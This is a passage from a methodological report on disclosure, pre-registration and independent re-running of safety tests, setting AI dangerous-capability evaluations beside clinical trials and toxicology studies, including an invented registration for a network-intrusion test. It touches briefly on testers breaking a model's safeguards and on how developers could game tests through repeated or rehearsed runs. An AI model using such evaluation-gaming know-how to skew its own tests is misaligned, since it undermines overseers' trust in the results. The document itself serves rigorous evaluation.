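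Both laws require disclosure, but they may not make it much more detailed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the more demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice passed.

### Objections to disclosure

It is reasonable to withhold details that could help an attacker, such as a working method for growing a pathogen or getting past a model's refusals. But most of the details missing from the 2025 reports, such as the number of questions in a test or the average score of human experts, would not help an attacker.

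Developers can often replace hazardous content with *metadata*, which describes the content without revealing it. They can say how many questions a test has, what skills it covers, who wrote it and how experts checked it. They can also print a sample question with the dangerous parts removed. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example with the pathogen and laboratory steps removed. Readers can still tell how demanding the test is, because the example keeps the question's structure and includes its difficulty ranking, the 54th percentile.

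*Tiered disclosure* gives different readers different amounts of detail. The Canadian advice distinguishes the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, which may need to know exactly how testers broke its safeguards. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar scale for what a company shares with outside testers, ranging from yes-or-no statements to details of its methods to full transcripts. Under STREAM, a developer that withholds sensitive details can still get credit if it shows them to an independent party and publishes that party's statement. The statement should specify what the party examined, as in "We read all 47 prompts and checked 60 transcripts", rather than just say "we reviewed the evaluation".

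Publishing questions can also spoil a test, because later models may train on them. A single sample question does little harm, and the Canadian advice is to keep a large share of the rest private. If testers choose at random which questions to publish, they can compare a model's scores on the published and private questions. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 published questions correctly but only 60 of 100 private ones. The standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the model has probably seen the published questions. Scores of 75 and 65 would be much less clear, since a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

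Trade secrecy is a fair reason to withhold a scaffold's code or the data used for further training, which may have taken months to develop, but a poor one for withholding the number of attempts or the token budget, which would hardly help a competitor. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

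The burden of disclosure is harder to judge. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences could meet many of their criteria, and a developer that kept proper logs will already have most of the information. But a human comparison can be expensive. In one of their invented examples, 15 experts work for up to eight hours each at $200 an hour, which comes to up to $24,000 before bonuses. STREAM allows a developer to explain why it didn't pay for a comparison. Reuel and colleagues warn that evaluators have rarely adopted forms that they must fill in by hand, so their own system collects results automatically. *EvalCards* (2025), a separate proposal despite its name, recommends measuring how much work reporting takes and how well readers understand the result. Until someone does this, neither side can say with confidence how large the burden is.

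If a detail is too sensitive even for trusted outsiders, the developer can save the full record and publish the file's hash in the report. An investigator who obtains the file years later can then check whether it has changed. If the file holds only a score from 0 to 100, anyone could hash all the possible values and find the match, so the developer should add a long random number to the file before hashing it. A hash can't show that the record was complete or truthful when the developer hashed it. The developer could also lose the file, so it is safer to leave an encrypted copy with a third party.

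### Rewriting a vague sentence

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update*, a 2026 system card, introduces a safety test made up of "conversations representative of challenging examples from production data". A reader can't tell from this sentence alone how many conversations there were, when they took place or how OpenAI chose them. The card then explains that OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates are therefore higher than in normal use.

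That explanation helps, but it leaves open which models had failed. If most of the cases came from one older model's mistakes, a new model could do better on them without being safer overall, because its own mistakes may occur in other conversations.

A checkable version could read as follows. All the details are invented.

> We tested the exact version that we released on August 12, with its content filters off. We used 1,200 conversations, drawn at random from the 9,400 between March and May in which GPT-5.5 gave a disallowed answer. The tested version wrote one reply to each, and a grading model judged that our policy allowed 1,128 of the replies (94.0%, with a 95% interval of 92.5% to 95.2%). On 400 replies that people had labelled, the grader missed 9% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones. This was the first of three complete runs, and the others gave 93.6% and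 94.3%. A government institute holds the conversations and the logs of all three runs.

A reader can now see that the test favours the new model over GPT-5.5 and can correct the score for the grader's mistakes. The grader flagged 6% of the replies as unsafe. If *u* is the true unsafe share, the grader should flag 0.91*u* + 0.02(1 − *u*) of the replies. Setting this equal to 0.06 gives a *u* of about 4.5%. The institute can check the rest by sampling the logs.

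## Registering a test before it is run

An auditor who compares a report with its protocol has to trust the date on the protocol. The sponsor or the laboratory usually keeps that document, and either could have rewritten it after seeing the results. *Pre-registration* removes this doubt by having the testers deposit the protocol with a third party, which timestamps it, before they collect any data.

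A registration should fix the endpoints and the settings, so that the testers can't later swap a bad result for a better one or lower the dose without disclosing it. It should also state which kinds of results they will exclude, such as runs in which a practice network crashed. It needs a *stopping rule*, which sets when the test ends, and a *decision threshold*, which defines what result would count as dangerous.

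A public registry also gives outsiders a list of tests that should have results. Mie and Rudén found the missing pesticide studies only because another regulator happened to have copies. With a public registry, they could have looked for entries without a report.

Registration does much less to prevent unsuitable settings and fabrication. A registered protocol can specify a rat strain that is insensitive to the test chemical, and a laboratory that fabricates body weights can make them fit the protocol.

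### Repeated runs

Suppose a model is dangerous, but the test is noisy enough that the model has a 30% chance of passing any one run by luck. A developer that may run the test five times and report one pass will succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 0.3)^5 = 0.83

The report of that pass would be accurate, and the developer needn't have meant to deceive anyone, since its staff might have believed that each failed run was faulty. The same kind of luck inflates the best score among many checkpoints.

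If the developer registers five runs and a rule for combining them, luck has little effect on the result. The table compares the dangerous model with a safe one that passes 90% of its runs, assuming the runs are independent.

| Registered rule | Dangerous model passes | Safe model passes |
|---|---|---|
| At least one pass in five | 83% | over 99.9% |
| At least three | 16% | 99% |
| At least four | 3% | 92% |
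| All five | 0.2% | 59% |

Requiring four passes out of five seems a sensible compromise, though someone worried enough about the dangerous model might insist on all five. Registration also protects the developer, because without it a critic could run the test five times and report one failure, with a 41% chance of making the safe model look dangerous.

### Heart trials before and after registration

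Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded. All 25 trials published in 2000 or later had entries in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the 30 earlier ones did.

| Effect on the primary endpoint | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
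|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 (40%) | 22 (88%) |
| Significant harm | 1 (3%) | 1 (4%) |

The fall in reported benefits is very unlikely to be due to chance. Kaplan and Irvin suspect that earlier researchers were free to choose whichever outcome looked best. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved some cardiovascular measure other than the primary endpoint. If those teams could have reported that measure as their main result, as many as 14 of the 25 trials (56%) could have shown a benefit, almost exactly the earlier rate.

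Some rival explanations fit the data badly. The share of trials that used placebos hardly changed (60% before and 64% after), so a shift towards comparing new drugs with other drugs is unlikely to explain why later trials found fewer benefits. Industry contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made favourable results more likely.

Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care has improved, so a new treatment has less to add. The Institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Because the registered and unregistered trials come from different periods, the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin accept that they haven't shown causation.

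Their table gives another reason for caution. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before then. Most of those teams probably registered their trials after starting them, though perhaps before seeing any results.

A comparison of trials from the same period avoids some of these problems. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration policy* reports favourable primary results in 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%), compared with 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). From the paper's figures, the rate was 69% (42 of 61) for teams that registered only after they had begun to measure the primary outcome. Registering that late can do little to constrain a team, yet these teams' results were closer to those of early registrants than to those of teams that never registered. Part of the gap may therefore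 come from other differences between teams that register and teams that don't.

The evidence is therefore consistent with registration reducing false claims of benefit, but it doesn't establish by how much. It also has little direct bearing on safety tests, where testers are usually tempted to choose an endpoint that shows no effect. Registration should limit that choice in the same way, although neither comparison measured whether it does.

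### Registered trials without results

A list of tests helps only if someone checks it. US law requires the sponsors of many trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of finishing. In 2026 the FDA found no results for 29.6% of the trials very likely covered by this requirement. That figure excludes phase 1 trials, which are usually the first tests of a drug's safety in people. On March 30 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials.

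Safety results may be the most likely to go unpublished. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, described an analysis of trials that drug companies had to run, or had promised to run, after regulators approved their products. Researchers had published 67 of the 76 completed trials. The publication rate was 94.4% for efficacy trials and 75% for safety trials.

Reporting seems to have improved. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* found that 36% of completed trials from 2007 had posted results, compared with 8.7% to 24.5% in earlier years. The median delay fell from 29 months for trials from 2007 to 10 months for those from 2020. These figures cover all registered trials, including many that were not required to report.

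Outsiders can also use the registry to press for missing results. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* describes a public website whose makers turned the reporting law into code and ran it on the registry's data. Nobody could build an equivalent for AI developers' safety tests, because developers have no general duty to register them.

In medicine, 30% of expected results are missing, which is bad. People outside AI companies can't even calculate this rate for AI safety tests, because they don't know how many results to expect.

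### Notification of chemical studies in the EU

Since March 2021, Regulation (EU) 2019/1381 has required companies to notify EFSA of each study they commission to support an application. The notice must give the study's title and scope, the laboratory's name, and the planned start and end dates. Laboratories in the EU must send a matching notice, so a company would need its laboratory's help to hide a study.

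An application is invalid if it relies on a study that the company failed to notify, or omits one that it did notify, unless the company has a good reason. The company can correct the fault and apply again, but the authorities then wait six months before they start assessing the application. The delay could be expensive for a firm with a new product to sell, but it seems a light penalty compared with the many years that EU authorities went without the missing brain studies.

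The rule creates a list of studies but doesn't require a notice to include endpoints, doses or statistical methods. Those are in the protocol that Good Laboratory Practice requires, which stays in the laboratory's archive. An inspector who can get both the notice and the protocol has most of what a full registration would contain, but the public doesn't.

The duty also covers only studies meant to support an EU application. A company could avoid notifying a new study by saying it was produced for American regulators, as Syngenta said of its brain studies. Repeating Mie and Rudén's comparison for studies begun after March 2021 could show whether companies do this.

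A similar duty will apply to many more chemicals. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2455* (2025) sets up a shared database of chemical information. According to the European Parliament's summary, businesses will have to give notice of studies they commission to support a regulatory submission, or as part of a safety assessment under the EU laws that the regulation lists. The duty starts on November 2, 2027, according to EU Transition Pathways, a European Commission website.

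Neither regulation covers most academic research on animals, which supplies much of the evidence in disputes such as the one over BPA. Researchers can register these studies voluntarily, for example at the Dutch website preclinicaltrials.eu or at the Animal Study Registry run by BfR, Germany's risk assessment institute. Both sites let researchers keep a plan private for a time so that rivals can't copy it. Even so, researchers have registered only a tiny share of animal experiments. Leading medical journals normally refuse to publish unregistered clinical trials, but journals rarely require registration for animal studies.

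### The registration of *Safety Under Scaffolding*

According to Gringras, almost no AI safety evaluations are pre-registered. *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the study of question formats and scaffolds described earlier, was pre-registered, so its record offers a rare chance to see how well a registered plan works in tests of AI.

Gringras deposited the plan on the Open Science Framework, a public website for research records, before collecting the data. The plan fixed the main hypotheses, the models, the scaffolds, the scoring, the exclusion rules and the main statistical model. It also set a margin of 2 percentage points, within which a scaffold would count as making no practical difference. The study departed from the plan in several ways.

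| Element | Registered plan | Actual study |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy questions | A set that turned out to test facts about AI | Opinion questions, added in an addendum |
| Models | Five | Six, with Mistral Large 2 added |
| Main statistical model | A mixed model with a separate baseline for each question | A logistic regression adjusted for repeated use of the same questions |
| Output limit with a scaffold | 2,048 tokens | 1,024 tokens, by mistake |
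| Alternative analyses | About 1,000 to 2,000 | 18 main ones and 384 exploratory ones |

The replaced questions were the most serious problem. They asked, for instance, whether the model used a self-attention mechanism, a standard component of language models. A wrong answer to that is a factual error, not flattery of the user. Registration couldn't prevent this mistake but made it hard to hide. Gringras kept the old questions as a comparison unrelated to safety and reported their results separately. Some early data came from the old questions, so an auditor should check whether anyone had seen scores before the addendum.

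The extra model, Mistral, matters less. Gringras added it before *unblinding*, when the analyst learns which results belong to which condition. Its score fell by 6.1 points under the map-reduce scaffold, close to the average fall of 7.3, so adding it can't have created the main finding.

Gringras gives a thin explanation for changing the statistical model, noting only that no diagnostics had been saved to show how well the registered model fitted. The change is very unlikely to matter for map-reduce, which had a large effect, but it might matter for the other two scaffolds. Their effects were only 0.8 points and stopped being statistically significant when Gringras left out Claude Opus 4.6.

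Without a registration, readers would rarely notice an error like the wrong output limit, because 1,024 tokens looks like a deliberate choice. A higher limit might also have prevented some exclusions. Gringras collected 62,808 answers and excluded 2,696 (4.3%). Of these, 2,000 came from the wrong version of Gemini, 625 were empty, 66 belonged to a different question from the one recorded, and 5 had no usable score. In 519 of the 625 empty answers, the model had reached its output limit.

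The registration also helped correct the scoring. In an earlier version of the paper, Gringras scored responses by searching for refusal phrases, although the registration specified an AI judge. Gringras later returned to the registered method, which changed several of the exploratory findings.

The registration also preserved predictions that failed. Gringras had made four predictions about individual benchmarks. The data supported one, failed to support two and contradicted the fourth, which was that scaffolds wouldn't affect truthfulness. Without a dated record, a less careful researcher could have rewritten the predictions to match the results.

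A follow-up experiment departed further from its own registration. The plan called for new questions, but all 600 had also appeared in the main study, and Gringras did not run the registered statistical tests. The paper presents the results as descriptive only. Its table of departures omits these changes and the replaced sycophancy questions, which it explains elsewhere. An auditor should therefore compare the full registration with the full paper rather than rely on the researcher's own list.

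### A biology trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. Over eight weeks in 2025, people with little laboratory experience attempted harmless tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

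The team registered the trial before the participants began. It registered the detailed statistical plan after the start, but before the data analysts knew who was in which group. The plan's one primary endpoint was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Success at individual tasks was a secondary endpoint.

| Status | Result | With AI | Internet only | Probability of an advantage this large by chance |
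|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 76% |
| Secondary | Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 5.9% |
| Supporting | Succeeded at growing cells, among people with good attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% | 2.5% |

After seeing the data, the team also pooled the tasks in a new model, an analysis the paper labels post hoc. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

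If the team hadn't named a primary endpoint, an AI company could have advertised the result in the first row of the table, and an alarmed critic could have advertised the one in the third. The paper mostly keeps the different kinds of result separate. Its discussion is less careful when it says that AI access improved cell growing, because the planned comparison of all 153 people just missed the usual 5% threshold. AI users succeeded about six days sooner on average, which gives the claim some other support. But the team tested four secondary endpoints without correcting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 19%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a much stricter threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims, and none of these results would meet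 it.

Hong and colleagues disclosed several changes to their rules. The most important came after the trial ended but before unblinding, when they lowered the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original figure. They explained that participants had received too little DNA to reach the original target, and they matched the new one to what their own staff could achieve. The reason is convincing, but the change altered part of the primary endpoint, so an auditor should ask how many people would have succeeded under each threshold.

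The team also replaced the registered statistical test, a z-test, with Fisher's exact test, because the z-test is unreliable when very few people succeed. Very few did on the primary endpoint, but 95 people succeeded at growing cells. For that task, Fisher's exact test gives a probability of 5.9%, while the simple z-test gives about 4%, which would have counted as significant. The z-test with a common correction for small samples also gives about 6%. The team made the change before it knew which group each person was in, so it couldn't have known how the change would affect the result. A registration should still state the exact version of the test, including any correction.

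Registration also didn't ensure that the trial was large enough. The team had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but fewer than 7% of either group did. The team estimated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The primary result is therefore weak evidence that the models gave no help.

### Exploratory tests and release schedules

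Registration allows testers to report unplanned findings, as long as they label them as such. This matters because testers often discover dangers while looking for something else. Gringras thought of the experiment on question format only after seeing the scaffold results, and the paper marks it as exploratory.

An unplanned finding should count for more when it suggests danger than when it suggests safety. A sign of danger gives the developer a good reason to delay a release while testers run a registered test to confirm it. If testers find a sign of safety after a failed test, the developer should confirm it with a new registered test before relying on it.

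Most of the plan doesn't depend on the final checkpoint, so developers can register it early even if they finish the model only days before its release. A developer can register the tasks, budgets, grader and threshold weeks ahead, then add the hash of the weights when testing begins. If it runs the same test on every model, it can reuse most of the text. It can also amend the plan when something goes wrong. On the second day of their trial, Hong and colleagues relaxed the standard for moving on from the first exercise because so few people had met it.

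If a model fails a test and the developer fixes the problem, the developer should be able to test it again. The retest needs a new registration that refers to the first one, and the report should give both results. Otherwise a developer could claim a fix after each failure and rerun the test until the model passes.

### Private rehearsals

A time stamp proves when an AI developer deposited a test plan, but not that nobody had already run the test. The developer can run a benchmark overnight, look at the score and register the test the next morning, whereas a drug company would find it hard to run a trial with thousands of patients in secret and register it afterwards.

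The developer can reduce this problem by choosing part of the test at random after registration. Hong and colleagues did something similar when assigning people to groups. They registered future times at which an independent statistician would take random numbers from a public source run by NIST, the US standards agency. Nobody could know those numbers in advance, and anyone could check them later.

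An AI developer could use such numbers to choose 40 tasks from a pool of 200. The developer then couldn't pick the 40 tasks on which the model happened to do best, though a rehearsal would still show roughly how well the model does across the pool. The developer could also rehearse several different tests and register only the one with the best result. The registration should therefore list every earlier run of the test and of any similar test, so that an auditor can compare the list with the developer's logs.

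### Sealed registrations

Publishing a plan could help an attacker, warn competitors about an unreleased model or let the test questions leak into training data. A *sealed registration* keeps the sensitive parts private but makes any later change to them detectable. The developer gives the full plan to a trusted third party and publishes only a title, a date and the hash of the file. As for a sealed report, the developer adds a random number to the file before hashing it.

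A hash alone does not prevent cheating. A developer could write 20 plans with different thresholds, publish 20 hashes and later reveal only the plan that its model satisfied. That plan would still match its hash. To prevent this, the registry should number each developer's entries, show how many remain sealed and set a date for opening each one. If the contents are still hazardous on that date, the third party can confirm that it has compared the plan with the results. Readers should treat an entry that nobody opens as a missing result.

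Registration websites differ in whether they eventually make every plan public. The Open Science Framework lets researchers keep a registration private for up to four years and then publishes it. AsPredicted keeps a registration private until one of its authors chooses to publish it. Hong and colleagues used AsPredicted and published their registration, but a team with an unwelcome result could leave its plan hidden indefinitely. AsPredicted can therefore prove what a team planned, but it doesn't give the public a complete list of studies.

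### Vague plans

Almost any test would satisfy the plan "We will assess the model's hacking ability." The more choices a plan leaves open, the more chances the testers have to find a result they like. Gringras listed 29 choices that could affect the analysis of *Safety Under Scaffolding*. If each had only two options, there would be more than 500 million possible analyses. Most would give similar answers, but a tester who wanted a particular result would need to find only one analysis that produced it.

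Tests of resistance to attack are especially easy to leave vague because the attack's success rate depends so much on the number of attempts. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* and called for reports to give results at numbers of attempts fixed in advance.

An auditor can check a plan for vagueness by giving it and some invented results to two analysts who work separately. If they reach different verdicts, the plan needs more detail. It is best to do this before the test, while the testers can still fix the wording without knowing whom it will favour.

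Even a precise plan works only if someone compares it with the report, as the COMPare team did for clinical trials.

### A model registration

The invented example below is for a test of whether an AI model can break into company networks. The threshold of four networks out of 40 keeps both false negatives and false positives rare. A model that could break into 20% of networks like these would fall below the threshold 2.8% of the time, and one that could break into only 2% would reach it 0.8% of the time.

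| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Decision | If the model reaches the threshold, we will not release it without extra safeguards and a new test. |
| Test article | The helpful-only version of the release candidate, with all filters off. We will add the hash of its weights before the first run. |
| Earlier runs | We have run this test twice on earlier checkpoints, which broke into one and two networks. We have run no similar test on this model. |
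| Tasks | 40 practice networks from a pool of 200. The NIST random number for noon UTC on January 18, 2027, will select them. |
| Effort | Five runs per network, with 50 million tokens per run. Cached input counts in full. |
| Scaffold and access | Version 3.2 of our scaffold. The machines have no internet access, and we will test the connection before each run. |
| Primary endpoint | The number of networks from which the model retrieves the hidden file in at least one of its five runs. A program will check the file. |
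| Threshold | Four or more networks. |
| Secondary endpoints | The success rate of a single run, and the number of networks broken into within 10 million and 25 million tokens. |
| Positive control | An older model that reliably breaks into three reference networks must break into at least two of them. Otherwise the test is void. |
| Exclusions | We will exclude and repeat a run only if the practice network fails. If the model refuses in more than 5% of runs, the test is void. |
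| Stopping rule | The test ends after 200 valid runs. Nobody will see the scores before then, and we will add no further runs. |
| Sealed material | A government institute holds the task descriptions and the scaffold code. We have published the hash of the file, and the institute will open it on January 18, 2028. |
| Results | We will publish every endpoint within 30 days of the last run or on the day of release, whichever comes first. If the test is void or we cancel the release, we will still publish within 30 days. |

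## Running the test again independently

Pre-registration sets a test's plan in advance, but only another run can show whether someone else gets the same result. In a re-run, an outsider performs the test again, whereas a re-analysis recomputes the results from the original records. The difference matters when those records may be false, as at IBT, where a technician invented individual mice to match a published table. But results also vary between runs when everyone is honest, so an auditor has to know how large a difference to expect.

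### Three kinds of re-run

| Kind of re-run | Claim it can test | What the outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact: every setting stays the same | The reported set-up produces the reported result | The same batch or model version and the full protocol; for AI, also the tasks, prompts, scaffold and grader |
| Varied: the same question, with some settings changed | The result holds outside the original set-up | The substance or model, and enough of the method to keep the other settings fixed |
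| New design: a different way of looking for the same harm | The conclusion about safety is right | Only the substance or model |

A clear failure to reproduce a result is most informative after an exact re-run, because it leaves few explanations other than an undisclosed setting, an error or a false report. If the re-run changed a setting, that change might explain the failure. A test with a new design is even less informative about the original. For example, the federal monkey study that followed the Tulane experiments gave good evidence about marijuana, but it couldn't show what, if anything, had gone wrong at Tulane.

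An exact re-run also repeats any mistakes in the original test. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems built by the research group Epoch AI. In June 2026 the group released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Two testers using the earlier version could have agreed on a model's score and both been wrong about its ability.

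The usual terms for these re-runs are not used consistently. Karmaus, Kreutz and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on variability of in vivo toxicology studies*, use "reproducibility" for results from identical methods and "replicability" for results from similar ones. The US National Academies use "reproducibility" for recomputing a result from the same data and code, which is a re-analysis. An auditor who reads that somebody reproduced a result should ask what they did.

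Outsiders can seldom rerun an AI safety test exactly without the developer's help, because the developer holds the tested version of the system and often the tasks too. A contract usually sets the terms of that help.

### How much animal tests vary

Repeated cancer tests in rodents often disagree. *Data Quality in Predictive Toxicology* (Gottmann, Kramer and colleagues, 2001) compared 121 pairs of tests from two parts of a large database, one holding US government studies and the other studies from the scientific literature. The paired tests agreed on whether a chemical caused cancer only 57% of the time. If each part had classed a random half of the chemicals as carcinogens, they would have agreed 50% of the time.

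An older comparison, *Reproducibility of results in "near-replicate" carcinogenesis bioassays* (Gold, Wright and colleagues, 1987), found much higher agreement. It included only tests of the same chemical, given by the same route to animals of the same sex and strain. The original researchers' conclusions agreed in 61 of 70 comparisons (87%).

The closer matching probably explains only part of the difference, because Gottmann and colleagues found that accounting for species, sex, strain and affected organ hardly improved the agreement. The literature half may also contain too many positive results, since academics have an incentive to publish findings of hazards. Gold's figure seems the better guide to how much agreement to expect from an exact re-run. Gottmann's is a reason for caution when comparing verdicts from unrelated studies.

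Near-identical tests may all show that a chemical causes cancer but give different estimates of the dose needed. Every test was positive in 35 of Gold's comparisons. The estimated doses that give half the animals tumours differed by no more than twofold in 40% of these 35, no more than fivefold in 80% and no more than tenfold in 90%. Tests that gave conflicting results on whether a chemical causes cancer tended to involve weak carcinogens, and those in mice also tended to be shorter than average.

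Karmaus and colleagues reviewed 27 analyses of other animal tests and rarely found agreement above 75%. Clear results are the most likely to repeat. In the rabbit eye test, a substance classed as harmless got the same classification again 94% of the time, compared with 16% for one classed as a mild irritant.

For studies that dose animals repeatedly, the review gives the typical error in the lowest harmful dose as 0.59 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 4, after allowing for recorded differences in design. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the doses found by two studies of the same chemical would have to differ about 40-fold for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. A 40-fold difference is uncomfortably large compared with the usual safety factor of 100.

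Harmful findings are harder to repeat than harmless ones. *Predicting toxicity of chemicals* reports that a toxic result recurred 69% of the time on average across several kinds of guideline test. If repeats are independent, a company that repeats such a test twice after a toxic result has about a 52% chance of getting at least one clean result, so one clean re-run is weak grounds for dismissing a harmful finding.

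### How much AI tests vary

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. They used two scaffolds and two randomness settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Nothing changed between the ten runs of each combination, yet the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

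Those are the widest gaps among ten runs, and two runs picked at random would usually differ by less. The standard deviation across runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At that median, two runs would differ by about 1.7 points on average.

Testers can set a model's *temperature*, which controls randomness, to zero, so that the model should always choose the most probable next token. This didn't remove the variation, because rounding and the way computers group requests can still change which token the model chooses. In one task at temperature zero, two runs of the same model began with the same 93 tokens. In one run, the model then looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the other it searched a whole folder and solved the task.

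Results on individual tasks vary much more between runs than total scores do. One combination solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average run. Over five runs, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so the outcome changed from run to run on 37.4% of the tasks. Longer tasks give runs more chances to diverge. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, describes a task on which one model's scores ranged from 0 to 0.679 in three runs from the same starting point. An outsider's failure to repeat a single striking success therefore doesn't show that the original result was false.

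### When a gap is too small to count

Suppose a developer reports that a model solved 50% of 200 hacking tasks, and an outsider's run gives 43%. If every attempt is like an independent coin toss, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.05

or 5 percentage points. Chance alone would keep the gap under about 10 points in 95% of such pairs, so a gap of 7 points is no evidence of a hidden setting.

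The coin-toss calculation suits two runs that use different tasks from the same pool. If both runs use the same tasks, the expected gap is smaller, because the model will solve some tasks every time and others never. One of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested averaged 63.5% on 500 tasks. The coin-toss calculation gives a standard deviation of 2.2 points for that score, but the measured standard deviation was 1.1. Their median standard deviation was 1.5 points, which implies that two runs of the same 500 tasks should stay within about 4 points of each other 95% of the time. For 200 similar tasks, the limit would be nearer 7 points, so the example above would be a borderline case. The auditor can avoid guessing by asking the developer for the scores of several identical runs.

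More runs make smaller differences detectable. For an 80% chance of finding a true difference of *δ* points at the 5% level, each side needs about

*n* = 15.7 × *σ*² / *δ*²

runs, where *σ* is the standard deviation between runs. If *σ* is 1.5, two runs each are enough to find a difference of 5 points, but a difference of 2 points takes nine and a difference of 1 point takes 36.

### Equivalence testing

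A re-run may find "no significant difference" only because it was too small to detect one. With 200 different tasks in each run, the comparison would miss a true gap of 10 points about half the time. If the developer's score is 54% and the outsider's is 45%, the difference isn't significant, but its 95% interval runs from about −1 to 19 points, so reporting that the outsider had confirmed the result would be wrong.

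*Equivalence testing* reverses the burden of proof. Before the re-run, the auditor chooses a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter for the decision. The auditor accepts that the results agree only if the data rule out a larger difference. To check this, the auditor usually calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and sees whether all of it falls within the margin. This is the same as running two tests at the 5% level, one for each direction.

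Small re-runs can't pass such a test. If two runs of 200 different tasks both scored exactly 50%, the 90% interval would still extend about 8 points either way, which is too wide for a 5-point margin. Each run would need about 1,700 tasks to have an 80% chance of establishing agreement within 5 points when the true scores are identical. Using the same tasks in both runs would reduce this number considerably.

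Epoch AI compared eight models' published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with its own results. It found no significant differences and concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores. But only GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen 3 pass an equivalence test that uses Epoch's standard errors and a margin of 5 points. Llama 4 Maverick's published score was 2.8 points above Epoch's, with a 90% interval for the difference of −1.8 to 7.4.

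Epoch's conclusion looks stronger when the eight comparisons are combined. On average, the published scores were 0.7 points higher than Epoch's, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 2.2 if the errors are independent. The data are therefore good evidence that these developers didn't exaggerate much as a group, but much weaker evidence that any individual score was right.

### CLARITY-BPA

In the bisphenol A dispute, each side had rejected the other's animals, doses or controls, so US health agencies and university scientists planned a joint programme, the Consortium Linking Academic and Regulatory Insights on BPA Toxicity (CLARITY-BPA). *NIEHS/FDA CLARITY-BPA research program update* (Heindel, Newbold and colleagues, 2015) describes its design. The FDA's laboratory in Arkansas ran the core study, a two-year guideline study under GLP. University teams received littermates of the core study's rats,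 or tissue from them, to look for effects that guideline studies don't usually measure.

Staff gave pregnant rats one of five doses of BPA, spaced tenfold apart from 2.5 to 25,000 micrograms per kilogram per day, and then dosed the pups directly by mouth. Dosing stopped at weaning for one set of animals and continued for life for another. As a positive control, other groups received the synthetic oestrogen used in contraceptive pills at 0.05 or 0.5 micrograms, doses chosen by the university researchers.

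The laboratory also dealt with several of the settings that had caused trouble before. It checked the purity of the BPA every six months and tested the feed, water, bedding and cages for stray BPA. It rejected one contaminated batch of dosing liquid. According to EFSA's *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*, the university researchers did not know which dose their animals had received.

The core study reported no adverse effects below 25,000 micrograms. At that dose, it reported some changes in the female reproductive organs and the male pituitary gland that might have been due to BPA. The higher dose of oestrogen had clear effects in females, so the test could detect at least some hormonal effects.

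Many of the academics disagreed. *CLARITY-BPA Academic Laboratory Studies Identify Consistent Low-Dose Bisphenol A Effects* (Prins, Patisaul and colleagues, 2018) reported effects on several organs and argued that harm began at 2.5 micrograms, the lowest dose tested. A later analysis of eight of the university studies reached the same conclusion. *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights* (2025) re-examined the core study and proposed a NOAEL of 25,000 micrograms. An industry group paid for that paper, and one of its three authors worked for the plastics company Covestro. The two sides had studied rats from the same litters, but their estimates of the highest dose without harm differed at least 10,000-fold.

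The case against the low-dose effects is mainly statistical. The core study measured several hundred endpoints, and testing 400 independent endpoints at the 5% level would produce about 20 false positives at each dose. Many of the differences appeared at one low dose and not at higher ones. The academics answer that hormone-like chemicals can behave this way, but a real effect with this pattern is hard to distinguish from a chance one.

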